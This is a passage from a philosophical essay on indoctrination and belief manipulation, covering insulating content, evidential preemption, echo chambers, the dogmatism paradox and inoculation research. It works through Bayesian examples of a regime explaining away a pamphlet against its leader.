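The two accounts differ on the case of a teacher who tells her class for one term that democracy is the best form of government and that only a wicked person would seriously consider any other. She then moves abroad and never thinks about the pupils again. By Ranalli's definition, she has indoctrinated them if their minds are now closed on the subject. On Raimondi's account, it is doubtful that she has, because the teacher never monitored or corrected how they think.

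Raimondi and Ranalli also disagree about a regime that never condemns doubt. Its officials welcome questions, answer each one soothingly, and visit anyone who seems unconvinced. Raimondi would call this skilful indoctrination. Ranalli's definition does not count it as indoctrination unless the answers imply that it is wrong to keep asking.

Ranalli's account better identifies the pupils who need help, while Raimondi's better shows who is controlling whom. On Ranalli's account, insulating content works through people's desire to be rational and good. *Indoctrination, Insulation, and Closed-Minded Belief* (2023), a student's thesis, argues that it can work through any motive. This change seems right, because a member of a sect who would lose all her friends if she left has a strong motive not to think about the alternatives, even if she sees nothing wrong with doubt.

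On Ranalli's account, a person can be indoctrinated with true beliefs, and with liberal democratic beliefs as easily as with fascist ones. Philosophers of education have long disagreed about whether people can be indoctrinated with truths. Antony Flew held that indoctrinators implant doctrines that are false or not known to be true, though he allowed that they might teach truths as part of a wider doctrine. I. M. M. Gregory and R. G. Woods said it was hard to make sense of someone trying to make a boy believe unshakeably that Big Ben is in London. J. P. White replied that a teacher could try to indoctrinate a pupil with the belief that Melbourne is the capital of Australia. He was also thinking of beliefs that are hardly doctrines, as when teachers convince children that they have limited intelligence.

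Ranalli and White have the stronger argument. Pupils who think that only monsters question democracy would have believed in fascism just as firmly if a fascist had taught them in the same way, so if they are right about democracy, it is because they were lucky in who taught them.

Battaly thinks that a closed mind is usually bad but can be a virtue in a hostile environment. Someone who lives under the regime and knows what the leader has done may be wise not to engage with the government's skillfully written newspapers, since she might not be able to answer their arguments.

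### Is it only more evidence?

A Bayesian could object that controlling a person's responses is no different from controlling her evidence. The citizen's belief in the plot came from testimony, just as her belief in the leader's modest habits did. Her "pattern of response" is only a large collection of beliefs about which sources to trust, and instilling it means giving her more evidence.

Much of this is correct. A doctor who warns a patient that a website sells fake cures changes how the patient will respond to everything on it, and no one would call that indoctrination. Even the woman in Yaffe's example can look like an ordinary reasoner who has acquired one very strange belief. Yaffe could reply that the patterns he describes also include desires and feelings, which aren't beliefs about sources, but that doesn't help much when the question is about belief.

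The best reply is to accept that counter-reasons are often evidence, and to assign probabilities in the earlier case of the plotters who only play chess. Suppose two citizens start with a credence of 0.2 that the leader is corrupt. One is 95% confident that an honest leader would have plotters against him, and the other is certain of it. The pamphlet moves the first citizen to 0.21 and leaves the second at 0.2, so their responses to the pamphlet alone are almost impossible to tell apart.

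Suppose that both later get a report of the chess games, and then a second, independent one. Each report is ten times as likely if there is no plot as if there is one, and neither tells them anything else about the leader. For the citizen who was 95% confident, the odds of a plot fall from 19:1 to 1.9:1 after the first report and to 0.19:1 after the second. The table shows how the pamphlet would affect her at each stage, using the same probabilities for it as before.

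| Chess reports she has received | Credence in a plot, if the leader is honest | Likelihood ratio of the pamphlet | Credence in corruption after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.21 |
| One | 0.66 | 1.44 | 0.26 |
| Two | 0.16 | 3.95 | 0.50 |

After two reports, the pamphlet that had meant almost nothing to her brings her to even odds. No number of chess reports would change the view of the citizen who was certain there was a plot. She assigns zero probability to there being no plot, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

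The objection therefore does not show that the doctor and the regime are doing the same thing. Someone who gives a person ordinary evidence about a source, as the doctor does, leaves her able to change her mind about it. The regime wants her to hold beliefs about sources that later evidence cannot shift. The difference is a matter of degree, because a credence of 0.999999 behaves very much like certainty over a human lifetime.

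Yaffe's point about tracking also holds. Bayes' rule covers how to update on evidence once it arrives, but not why it arrived. Koresh reassures Manipulated because she is wavering, and he would reassure her whether or not he was the messiah. If she knew that, she would give his reassurances a likelihood ratio of 1 and ignore them. *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief* (DiPaolo and Simpson 2016) discusses how people should respond to learning where their beliefs came from. Other philosophers had argued that such discoveries matter only indirectly, by reminding people that others disagree with them or that they can make mistakes. DiPaolo and Simpson think these discoveries can matter directly.

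Some cases remain unclear. A child whose sincere parents have told her that outsiders lie may be very sure of it, but if nobody has ever given her a good reason to think otherwise, we can't tell whether she could change her mind. In another case, a citizen would give up her belief in the plot after two chess reports, but the regime makes sure she never gets one. Her judgement is sound, and a censor is protecting the belief that makes her dismiss the pamphlet. Controlling evidence and controlling responses are so entangled in her case that choosing one description would be arbitrary.

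### Is the follower irrational?

Raimondi calls the siblings' way of reasoning defective, but she avoids saying that such people have lost the ability to reason. She quotes the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen on echo chambers, which are communities whose members have learned to distrust outside sources and to trust inside ones too much. Nguyen says that once members have the beliefs that discredit outsiders, what they go on to think and do is "surprisingly close to rational". Very similar beliefs would serve them well in other circumstances. For example, a member of the resistance may distrust the official newspapers as completely as the brother distrusts pamphlets, and also because people she relies on told her to, but in her case those people are right.

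Neil Levy defends such believers at greater length in *Bad Beliefs* (2021). Nobody can check more than a tiny part of what they believe, so people have to rely on cues about whom to trust. Levy argues that many people with bad beliefs have followed these cues sensibly, but in surroundings that others have filled with misleading ones. He thinks the remedy is to repair those surroundings.

Mona Simion disagrees. In *Resistance to Evidence* (2024), she treats a failure to take up easily available evidence as a malfunction. In her view, the function of our cognitive capacities is to produce knowledge, much as the function of lungs is to take in oxygen, and lungs that fail to take it in when there is plenty available are not working properly. By this standard, the brother's coherent story is not enough to show that his mind is working properly.

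The brother's beliefs could be perfectly coherent, like those of the citizen who is certain of the plot. The problem would then be in how he came to hold them and whether anything could change his mind.

His sister is in more trouble, because the pamphlet increases her confidence. Suppose she was 60% sure that the leader was a great man and thought it equally likely that a hostile pamphlet would or would not appear that year. If the pamphlet takes her to 70%, a year without one should have taken her down to 50%, since her credence, like the judge's, has to average out where it started:

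(0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6

If a year without accusations would also have raised her confidence in the leader, or left it at 60%, she has broken the rules of probability. It is hard to believe that she would have trusted him less because nobody had accused him.

Another check is whether the order in which people receive evidence affects what they believe. Raimondi discusses Thomas Kelly's argument that this order should make no difference to what it is reasonable to believe. Bayes' rule has the same implication, because multiplying by two ratios gives the same answer in either order. If one twin hears the regime's story before the pamphlet's, the other hears them in reverse, and each dismisses the second story as a lie, the twins will end up with opposing beliefs on the same evidence, and at least one of them must be reasoning badly.

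Kelly is criticising a kind of dogmatism named after Saul Kripke. The dogmatist reasons that since his belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, so he can ignore it. Kripke's original puzzle was about someone who actually knows what he believes, which makes the reasoning much more tempting. The siblings don't know that the leader is great, but they think they do, and to them that feels the same as knowing.

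Nguyen and Levy are therefore right about many followers, including the citizen who heard about the plot from every teacher she ever had, but they are wrong about the sister. Simion's view captures a possibility that theirs can miss, that a person can handle her own beliefs reasonably and still fail to learn about the world. A manipulator can use either kind of follower, and the reasonable ones may be more useful to him because they will sound more convincing to other people.

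### What separates indoctrination from teaching

Teachers also change how their pupils respond to reasons, and they should. The common test for telling teaching from indoctrination, whether someone appeals to reason or bypasses it, gives wrong answers in both directions. Children learn their multiplication tables by drill and learn to wash their hands because an adult tells them to, and few people would call either of these indoctrination. The sister spent an entire evening reasoning, so the test would wrongly count what she did as teaching.

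Moti Gorin argues against this idea more generally in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), claiming that manipulation need not bypass or damage anyone's reason. In one of his examples, a man who wants an entire inheritance gives the other heir good arguments that God does not exist, knowing that the other heir thinks life without God is not worth living. The victim follows the arguments correctly and kills himself. Gorin suggests that this is manipulation because the man's way of influencing his victim is not guided by the reasons the victim has.

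A fairly good test is whether what someone teaches would change if the facts were different. The regime's officials would give the same answers to the pamphlet whether or not its charges were true. A good chemistry teacher would teach something else if the experiments had come out differently, so her pupils' beliefs depend, through her, on the facts.

Another approach defines indoctrination by the teacher's intention. I. A. Snook said that to indoctrinate is to teach with the intention that pupils believe something regardless of the evidence. Beddor's lecture slides (2023) give cases for and against this sort of definition. In the case for it, a teacher tells Fred that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, without meaning him to believe it dogmatically. Even if Fred does, it seems wrong to say she indoctrinated him, which suggests that intention matters. The case against it involves Mark, a fervent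 Marxist who teaches political philosophy and may indoctrinate his class without realising it. Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, sided with those who think intention is not necessary, and complained that the debate had neglected what the learner goes through.

Garnett compares the learners using two imaginary schools. At Indoctrination High, pupils acquire beliefs that no new evidence can shake. At Enlightened College, teachers present what they teach as provisional and try to give students the ability and the wish to criticise it. Teachers at both schools want their pupils to believe the truth, but those at Indoctrination High think they already know it, so in practice they want pupils to believe a particular list of things. Teachers at Enlightened College want their students to believe whatever turns out to be true, which is a much less specific aim, and they can't reliably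 predict what their students will conclude. For both reasons, they have less control over the adults their students become.

Unpredictability isn't enough by itself. Garnett imagines a teacher who puts a device in each pupil's brain that generates beliefs at random. She would have very little control over the pupils, but they would be hopelessly irrational.

In *Liberal indoctrination and the problem of community*, Charles Harvey argues that even a college education in critical exposure indoctrinates students into a particular style of belief. A religious parent, for example, will see this in a son who comes home from college asking for proof of everything. Harvey supports this sort of education, but he thinks that no analysis of the word "indoctrination" can remove the indoctrinating parts from it.

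The college does instil a pattern, but it leaves its students able to question that pattern. A graduate could read the critics of liberal education, decide that they are right, and join a monastery. The college would lose this defence if its teachers told students that only fools and bigots doubt the value of critical thinking, because that would be the kind of insulating content Ranalli describes.

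A person with an open mind can still be under someone else's control. Garnett discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele in which Diana, a supremely intelligent being, assembles a human zygote atom by atom so that, thirty years later, the man who grows from it will carefully weigh his reasons and then do exactly what she wanted. He is as open to evidence as anyone. Diana doesn't need to make him closed-minded, because she can foresee every time he will change his mind. Garnett thinks ordinary manipulators have to make their followers rigid because they can't predict people nearly so well.

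## Warnings that disarm contrary evidence before it arrives

A manipulator who cannot predict everything his followers will hear can still tell them in advance how to interpret it. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption. In the simplest case, the speaker says "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer 2024) repeats one of Begby's examples, in which the American television commentator Bill O'Reilly told his viewers in 2015 that wages had fallen under President Obama. O'Reilly said that Obama would blame the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were machines replacing workers and the high cost of doing business.

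O'Reilly told viewers that the recession explanation was coming and that he didn't accept it, but he didn't argue against it. Begby calls this neutralisation. In the other form, source discrediting, the speaker attacks the people who will supply the contrary evidence, as the regime does when it tells citizens that pamphlets come from plotters. Both forms suit a speaker who knows his audience will hear the other side when he isn't there to answer it.

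### Why trusting a speaker might mean trusting the warning

Begby argues in *Evidential Preemption* (2021) that such warnings can change what it is rational for people to believe. This goes further than the point, undisputed in this debate, that they can influence people. His argument starts from ordinary trust. Suppose a friend who used to live in Lisbon tells a visitor that the tram is quicker than the bus. If the visitor is justified in believing her, he is also justified in assuming that she has seen a fair sample of the evidence and weighed it sensibly. If he thought she had ignored half of it, he would trust her less.

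Now she adds that the hotel staff will recommend the bus. This warning is part of her assessment of the evidence, which the visitor already has grounds to trust. Begby concludes that he generally cannot accept what she says about the tram and reject the warning. When the hotel clerk recommends the bus, the visitor has already allowed for it. Begby's (2021) book chapter, also called *Evidential Preemption*, describes such testimony as information the hearer has already conditionalised on, meaning that he has already updated his credences to reflect it.

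The chapter is part of a larger argument that prejudiced beliefs can be justified. If a boy's elders warn him that outsiders will deny what they have taught him about some group, he may be justified in discounting the denials. McKenna, reviewing Begby's *Prejudice*, points out that Begby mainly shows that prejudiced beliefs would be justified under certain conditions, and doesn't try to show that many actual ones are.

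Begby's argument from trust works better for familiar talking points, such as the recession, than for new evidence. Suppose a neighbour says the bakery is open because she walked past it at nine. Her listener can trust what she saw and still change his mind at noon when he finds a "closed" sign on the door. Similarly, a teacher who warns the citizen about pamphlets may have considered the usual accusations carefully, but she hasn't seen the pamphlet that reproduces the leader's bank records, so the citizen's trust in her assessment doesn't extend to it.

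### What a warning does to the pamphlet

Begby also makes a Bayesian argument that evidence a person strongly expects cannot change her mind much. Before any warning, the citizen in the example expected to see pamphlets against 42 leaders in 100, and reading one raised her credence in corruption from 0.2 to 0.43.

Suppose instead that her teacher has warned her about the plotters, and she now puts the probability of a plot at 0.95. Suppose too that the warning leaves her opinion of the leader alone. The probability of a pamphlet against an honest leader is now (0.95 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.86, and her overall probability of seeing one is

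(0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.86) = 0.868

The same pamphlet now takes her only from 0.2 to 0.21, because she was nearly sure it would come.

A citizen who half believes the warning puts the probability of a plot at 0.5, whether the leader is corrupt or honest. The table shows what she should expect among 100 such leaders.

| Leader | Number of leaders | Number with a pamphlet against them |
|---|---|---|
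| Corrupt, with plotters | 10 | 9 |
| Corrupt, without plotters | 10 | 9 |
| Honest, with plotters | 40 | 36 |
| Honest, without plotters | 40 | 4 |

Of the 58 leaders with pamphlets, 18 are corrupt, so her credence in corruption rises to 18/58, or 0.31. But 45 of the 58 have plotters against them, so her credence in the plot rises from 0.5 to 45/58, or 0.78. The pamphlet makes her more suspicious of the leader, but she also believes the warning more because it predicted the pamphlet.

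The next pamphlet will therefore raise her credence in corruption by less. She now thinks that if the leader is honest, the probability that he has plotters against him is 36/40, or 0.9. Assuming a second pamphlet is as likely as the first was in each of the four cases, the probability that it appears if the leader is honest is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.82, or about 1.1, down from 1.8 for the first pamphlet. Her credence in corruption rises only from 0.31 to 0.33.

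It would be a natural mistake for the citizen to conclude that her teacher must be right about the leader because she was right about the pamphlet. Before the first pamphlet, honest leaders with enemies outnumbered corrupt leaders by 40 to 20. Afterwards they outnumber them by 36 to 18, which is still two to one. The pamphlet almost rules out an honest leader with no enemies, but it doesn't help the citizen tell an honest leader with enemies from a corrupt one. A teacher covering up for a corrupt leader could have made the same prediction.

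The warning itself might also make her suspicious. If corrupt regimes are twice as likely as honest ones to warn people about pamphlets, hearing the warning should raise her credence in corruption from 0.2 to 0.33 before she sees any pamphlet.

### The stranger and the law professor

Butzer thinks warnings often damage the speaker's own case in this way. In his first example, a man who has lost his phone asks a stranger for the time. She says it is 2 PM, and he reasonably believes her. But if she had added that other people may tell him it is 4 PM, he would have less reason to believe her, because people would not normally disagree about the time.

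Begby had anticipated cases like this. He says that preemption works best where people expect antagonism, as in politics, because they can then easily see why others would be wrong or want to mislead. So Butzer changes the topic to the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights. A passer-by says that others will defend the decision, but that the court should have respected precedent. The next passer-by does defend it. Butzer thinks it would be absurd to ignore the second person, and even more absurd to trust the first more because she predicted the disagreement.

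If a professor of constitutional law gives the same opinion with the same warning, her listener can reasonably discount what he later hears from pundits and people in bars. Butzer argues that he could have discounted them anyway, because she knows much more about the subject than they do. If an equally eminent professor disagrees with her, the warning doesn't entitle the listener to ignore the disagreement.

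Thomas Kelly made related criticisms in a 2024 paper, *Can prejudiced beliefs be rational?*, which Butzer discusses. Kelly imagines two experts, Smith and Jones, who would each warn a listener about the other. A coin toss decides which one the listener meets first. If the first expert's warning neutralises the second's testimony, the listener's opinion depends on the coin. Kelly thinks this is irrational, since the order of the evidence shouldn't matter.

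In his reply the same year, Begby agreed about the coin toss. He suspected, though it was "hardly more than a hunch", that order might matter when much of the evidence is about other evidence. He also pointed out that a speaker can get much the same effect after the contrary evidence arrives by saying "he would say that, wouldn't he?" But he defended preemption for a case where the listener has good reason to trust Smith and knows nothing about Jones. Without Smith's warning, the listener might have had to lower his credence when Jones, who seems sincere, contradicted Smith.

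Butzer answers that the listener should still lower his credence, but should do so as soon as Smith says that Jones will disagree, because he then knows that an apparently credible person disagrees. Suppose the listener starts at even odds and thinks that Smith is right nine times in ten and that a stranger like Jones is right six times in ten. Smith's word raises the odds to 9 to 1. Jones's disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 divided by 0.6, which lowers them to 6 to 1.

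| What Smith says | Credence in Smith's claim after Smith speaks | Credence after Jones disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Only his claim | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| His claim, and that Jones will disagree | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| His claim, and a convincing reason to think Jones would disagree whatever the truth | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The middle row shows Butzer's view, on which the warning makes the listener take Jones's disagreement into account earlier but doesn't change his final credence. Butzer notes that if the listener wasn't quite certain Jones would disagree, his credence should drop slightly further when Jones does. A listener who stays at 0.90 in the middle row has made a mistake, because he has never counted Jones's disagreement. He didn't count it when Smith mentioned it, because Smith was dismissing it, or when Jones spoke, because he already expected it.

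Butzer's criticism doesn't apply to the bottom row, because he explicitly limits it to neutralisation. If Smith credibly says that Jones works for the other side, the listener learns something new about Jones. Kelly's principle about order allows this too, because the information would have the same effect if it came after Jones had spoken. The regime's story about plotters belongs in this row. Its effect depends entirely on how much the citizen trusts whoever tells it, and Butzer explains O'Reilly's success in the same way. Viewers who already considered O'Reilly an excellent source would have sided with him against Obama without a warning, but not against another commentator whom they trusted more.

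Begby is therefore right that a warning can make it rational to dismiss contrary testimony, but, as Butzer argues, merely predicting disagreement is not enough. The speaker must have the listener's trust, earned or not, and use it to make a claim about the other source. This requirement limits what a stranger can do, but it hardly restrains parents, teachers or a regime that runs the schools.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

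When a whole community passes on such warnings, it can become an echo chamber. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes these from epistemic bubbles, which leave out relevant voices without discrediting them. As an example of a bubble, he imagines getting all his news from professors of aesthetics, who are intelligent and reliable. They keep him fully informed about opera, but he could miss his country's slide into fascism.

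People in bubbles also tend to become too confident because they hear so much agreement. If someone who believes in the paleo diet chooses advisers because they share his belief, they will all recommend the diet. Their agreement should count for much less than if he had chosen them on some other basis.

Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a group whose members distrust outsiders, overrate one another, and must share certain core beliefs, some of which support this gap in trust. He draws on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh, who constantly attacked the mainstream media and gave his listeners counter-explanations of opposing views. In these explanations, he attacked both the view and the integrity of anyone who held it.

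The two problems need different remedies. If the citizen has simply never seen a pamphlet, showing her one takes her from 0.2 to 0.43. In an echo chamber, she may have access to every pamphlet and think they are all lies. Nguyen complains that several researchers have dismissed worries about echo chambers after finding that liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites. That finding is evidence against bubbles, but people can visit the same sites and still be in an echo chamber.

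Exposure to outside criticism can even make an echo chamber stronger. Nguyen gives the example of a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control the minds of everyone outside the group and will make them call it a cult. Each time an outsider does so, the leader has made another successful prediction, which Nguyen says gives followers some reason to trust him more. It can't be a strong reason, because a successful prediction supports a prophet over a fraud only if the fraud would have been less likely to get it right, and a fraud would also expect people to call his group a cult.

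Members of an online forum believed in Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child sex trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. One of them, Edgar Welch, went into the restaurant with an assault rifle to investigate. He found no children there and surrendered to the police. Other members decided that he was a paid actor and took his report as further proof of a powerful conspiracy.

Conspiracy theories also make agreement among sources count for less. Suppose three scientists each give evidence that triples the odds of some claim. Together they multiply the odds by 27 if they worked independently, but only by 3 if one funder wrote all their reports, because the reports then count as a single piece of evidence. Members of an echo chamber who attribute every outside voice to the same conspiracy can therefore dismiss a hundred scientists almost as easily as one.

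Begby (2022) is more sympathetic to people who join echo chambers, arguing in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* that we all need other people to check our reasoning, and have to start from our own beliefs when deciding whom to trust. Someone with a reasonable level of confidence in her political views should think that people who share them are more likely to be well informed. If another group disagrees with her about gun control, abortion, immigration and much else, she may come to see its members as "anti-peers", who are right less often than chance. Their opposition then becomes a reason to hold her view more firmly.

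Treating an accusation as evidence of innocence can be coherent. If the citizen thinks that certain pamphleteers are right only 40% of the time when they call a leader corrupt or honest, their accusation has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 divided by 0.6, and her credence in corruption should fall from 0.2 to 0.14. But she should then also treat their praise as equally strong evidence of corruption. A person who ignores her opponents when they agree with her and counts them as anti-peers only when they disagree is not following Begby's reasoning.

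Nguyen's point about the paleo diet also weakens Begby's argument. If someone chose her political allies because they agreed with her, she learns little from finding that they still do. She learns more when they agree with her on a new question, though less than if they had formed their opinions independently. Begby accepts that echo chambers can be bad for society, but he argues that in a public debate full of deception, relying on a chosen few may be an individual's best protection, and that her choice alone won't make the debate better or worse.

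Both philosophers warn that hearing more from the other side may not help, and experiments have had mixed results. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an account that repeated messages from the opposing side. Republicans who followed a liberal account became more conservative, while Democrats who followed a conservative one changed little. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla got a more hopeful result when they paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month in 2020. The viewers learned about events that Fox had barely covered, changed some of their opinions, and became more doubtful that Fox would report bad news about Donald Trump. Much of this faded once the payments stopped. Still, Nguyen gives Fox as an example of an echo chamber, so at least some of its audience must have been easier to reach than his account suggests. A month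 of television, unlike a single pamphlet, also gives viewers time to form their own opinion of the source.

### The dogmatism paradox

Followers who are confident enough can conclude that all contrary evidence is false without being told so. Kripke's dogmatism paradox is the most tempting form of this reasoning. Suppose a woman knows that her train leaves at 6:10. She also knows, then, that any evidence for another time is misleading, so she should apparently decide now to ignore whatever the station clerk tells her. Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion is absurd.

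Gilbert Harman gave the standard answer, which is that new evidence can destroy knowledge even when the evidence is misleading. Once the clerk tells her that the timetable changed this morning, she no longer knows that the train leaves at 6:10, so she can't use that knowledge to dismiss what he said. The philosopher Roy Sorensen adds that before she asked, she may have known that if the clerk said otherwise, he would be wrong. Sorensen calls this "junk knowledge" because she loses it as soon as she learns that the clerk does say otherwise.

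If she is 95% confident of the time on each of 2,000 evenings, she can expect to be right on 1,900 and wrong on 100. The clerk might contradict her on 1% of the evenings when she is right, which is 19, and on half of those when she is wrong, which is 50. The claim "if the clerk contradicts me, he is wrong" is false on only those 50 evenings, so she can be 97.5% confident of it. But this is mostly because she doesn't expect him to contradict her. She is right on only 19 of the 69 evenings when he does, so if he contradicts her, her confidence about the time should fall to about 28%.

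Harman's answer explains why she can't ignore the clerk once he has spoken, but not quite why she shouldn't avoid him while she still knows the time. The obvious reply is that most of what people know still leaves some chance of error, and a 5% chance of missing the train is reason enough to spend a minute talking to him.

A warning that all criticism of the leader is lies gives the citizen a ready-made version of the dogmatist's argument, even if she never knew him to be honest.

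### Experiments on inoculation

Psychologists have studied advance warnings since the early 1960s, mostly in the hope of protecting people from manipulation. William McGuire began the work at a time when many Americans worried about the brainwashing of prisoners in the Korean War. He thought that people might be vulnerable because nobody had challenged their beliefs, just as someone raised in a germ-free environment is vulnerable to disease. Hearing a weakened version of the opposing argument might protect them the way a vaccine does.

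McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this on beliefs that almost everyone in their culture took for granted, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some students received arguments supporting the belief, while others read arguments against it together with refutations. The supporting arguments gave students little protection when they later read an attack on the belief, but the refutations gave them a good deal. The refutations also helped against arguments the students had not seen before.

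That last result is impressive, but troubling if the belief is false. McGuire measured how well people resisted attacks on their existing beliefs, and his method doesn't require the attacks to be wrong. A regime could use it to protect citizens' admiration for the leader, even from accusations that nobody had yet made or refuted.

Modern researchers have moved away from defending particular beliefs. They now use prebunking, which teaches people to recognise false claims or manipulative techniques before they meet them. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) made short videos about techniques such as emotionally manipulative language and false dichotomies. Viewers became better at recognising these techniques, by about five percentage points when the videos ran as YouTube advertisements. Other studies have used *Bad News*, a game in which players learn the techniques of fake news by pretending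 to produce it.

A programme like this can seem to work simply by making people more suspicious. Suppose a reader believes 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. After training, she believes 55% of the true ones and 25% of the false ones. The training would look successful in a study that showed her only false headlines, but she is hardly any better at telling true from false. If 95 of every 100 stories she sees are true, she now rejects about 14 more true stories and, on average, less than one more false one.

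Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) looked for this problem in earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. They used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of thing apart from her general tendency to say yes or no. They found that the games had not improved players' ability to tell true news from false, and had mainly made them more inclined to call news false.

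Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) reported a similar problem with other common measures, including fact-checks and media literacy tips. In experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, these reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of true ones. Warnings about deepfakes seem to have the same problem. John Ternovski and colleagues (2022) found that they led people to disbelieve genuine political videos without making them better at spotting fakes.

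More recent results are more favorable to inoculation, though not conclusive. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2024) found that a video about emotional manipulation helped people tell true news from false only when it was combined with a reminder to think about accuracy. Johannes Leder and colleagues (2024) got better results from *Bad News* by adding exercises with feedback. Almog Simchon and colleagues (2025) applied signal detection methods to the combined data from more than thirty inoculation experiments, and concluded that inoculation helps people tell reliable from unreliable news without making them generally more suspicious. Some members of that team helped develop inoculation treatments, so a replication by outsiders would be useful. The evidence so far suggests that well-designed training helps somewhat and that vague warnings can easily do harm.

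It may also matter whether people receive facts or only a warning. John Carey and colleagues (2025) tested prebunking messages about election fraud in the United States and Brazil. The messages explained how officials keep elections secure, and they increased confidence in the results. A further experiment in the United States suggested that the messages could work without an explicit warning about false claims.

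### Accusations of "fake news"

A politician who calls the press "fake news" also warns people in advance, but he doesn't teach them how to recognise a false story. Emily Van Duyn and Jessica Collier (2019) showed some participants tweets about fake news from politicians and other prominent people, then asked all the participants to judge several news stories. Those who had read the tweets trusted the media less and were less accurate at identifying real news, because they had become more suspicious without learning anything about the stories they were judging.

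An accusation against a particular outlet seems to have a narrower effect. Jana Egelhofer and colleagues (2022) found that when a politician accused a news outlet of spreading disinformation, people trusted that outlet less and considered its story less accurate. Trust in the media in general fell only among people with strong populist attitudes. (A politician can also wait until a damaging true story appears and then call it fake, which relies on explaining evidence away afterwards.)

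These experiments measure reactions to one or a few messages, whereas Limbaugh's listeners heard him for hours every week. They can't show what years of accusations do, or how much distrust of the media comes from politicians and how much from journalists' own mistakes. They give some support to the bottom row of the table about Smith and Jones. People will lower their opinion of a source because someone tells them to, often without checking whether he has a good reason.

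### When a warning protects people

Begby calls the exploitative use of preemption "epistemic grooming", but he also thinks that warnings can guide people through evidence too complicated for them to judge alone. For example, a nurse may tell a patient that his arm will ache for two days after an injection, and that the ache doesn't mean he has an infection. Without this warning, he might draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. She will probably also tell him which evidence to take seriously, by asking him to come back if the arm is still sore after a week.

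The regime's warning has no such limit, since it covers any accusation against the leader. This difference affects the likelihood ratios. Suppose the plotters use an old printing press that leaves a smudge on 80% of the pamphlets they print against honest leaders, while only 5% of other pamphlets have the smudge. If the citizen who half believes in the plot learns this from her teacher, a smudged pamphlet should lower her credence in corruption from 0.2 to 0.03, and a clean one should raise it to 0.61. Without this information, either pamphlet would raise it to 0.31. The specific warning makes her more responsive to evidence, even though it leads her to dismiss about half of the pamphlets she might see.

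To protect people, the warning also has to be true, or the teacher must at least have good grounds for it. If she invented the smudge, the citizen will respond confidently to a meaningless mark. The test that separates teaching from indoctrination works here too. The nurse would change her advice if patients with sore arms kept turning out to have infections, but the regime's officials would keep talking about plotters whatever they found out.

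The warner's good intentions are a less helpful test. A shopkeeper who warns customers that a rival's heaters catch fire may only want to sell more of his own, but the warning still helps them if it is true. A sincere parent can do lasting harm by teaching a child that everyone outside the family lies.

The hardest cases involve warnings that are true at the time but too broad. During an epidemic, a health ministry might tell people to ignore all rumours about a new vaccine, and every rumour then circulating might be false. If doctors discover a real side effect the following year, the people who took the ministry's advice most seriously may be the last to believe them.

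## Explaining contrary evidence away after it arrives

A regime that did not warn its citizens about a pamphlet can still answer it after they have read it. Waiting even has an advantage, because the regime then knows exactly what it has to explain. The regime usually offers another cause for the same evidence.

### Two causes for one pamphlet

A man comes home and finds his lawn wet. It may have rained, or his neighbour's sprinkler may have reached it. If he then sees the sprinkler spraying over the fence, he should think rain less likely, even though sprinklers don't affect the weather. This is called explaining away, because once he accepts one cause, the wet lawn gives him much less reason to believe in the other.

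The citizen's pamphlet also has two possible causes, a corrupt leader and a plot against him. Before reading it, she gives corruption a probability of 0.2 and a plot 0.25, and she thinks neither makes the other more likely. As before, the probability of a pamphlet is 0.1 if the leader is honest and nobody is plotting against him, and 0.9 otherwise. The table shows what she should expect among 200 such leaders.

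| Leader | Number of leaders | Number with a pamphlet against them |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt, with plotters | 10 | 9 |
| Corrupt, without plotters | 30 | 27 |
| Honest, with plotters | 40 | 36 |
| Honest, without plotters | 120 | 12 |

Of the 84 leaders with pamphlets, 36 are corrupt, which gives the same 0.43 as before. Forty-five have plotters, so her credence in a plot rises from 0.25 to 0.54. If she then becomes certain that there was a plot, only those 45 leaders matter. Nine of them are corrupt, so her credence in corruption returns to 0.2, its value before she read the pamphlet.

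The regime can get part of this effect without proving anything. Suppose it announces that it has uncovered a plot, and she thinks such an announcement is three times as likely if there is a plot as if there isn't. Her credence in corruption should then fall from 0.43 to 0.31, about halfway back to what it was before the contrary evidence arrived.

A plot fully explains away the pamphlet only if plotters would have produced the same pamphlet against an honest leader. Suppose this one reproduces bank records that look genuine, and plotters are ten times as likely to get hold of such records if the leader is corrupt. Even a citizen who is certain of the plot should then raise their probability that the leader is corrupt from 0.2 to 0.71. The plot explains why somebody printed the pamphlet but not the records in it, a distinction people often miss when they learn that a source has a bad motive.

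### When an accusation counts in the leader's favour

With a different story, the regime can make the pamphlet raise the citizen's opinion of the leader. Suppose her teachers have told her that the country's enemies attack honest leaders, who stand in their way, and spare corrupt ones, whom they can bribe. She now thinks that a pamphlet will appear with probability 0.9 if the leader is honest and 0.3 if he is corrupt. The likelihood ratio for corruption is therefore 1/3, and her odds after reading the pamphlet are

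1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12

Her credence in corruption falls from 0.2 to 1/13, or about 0.08. The pamphlet's wording is unchanged, and her arithmetic is correct.

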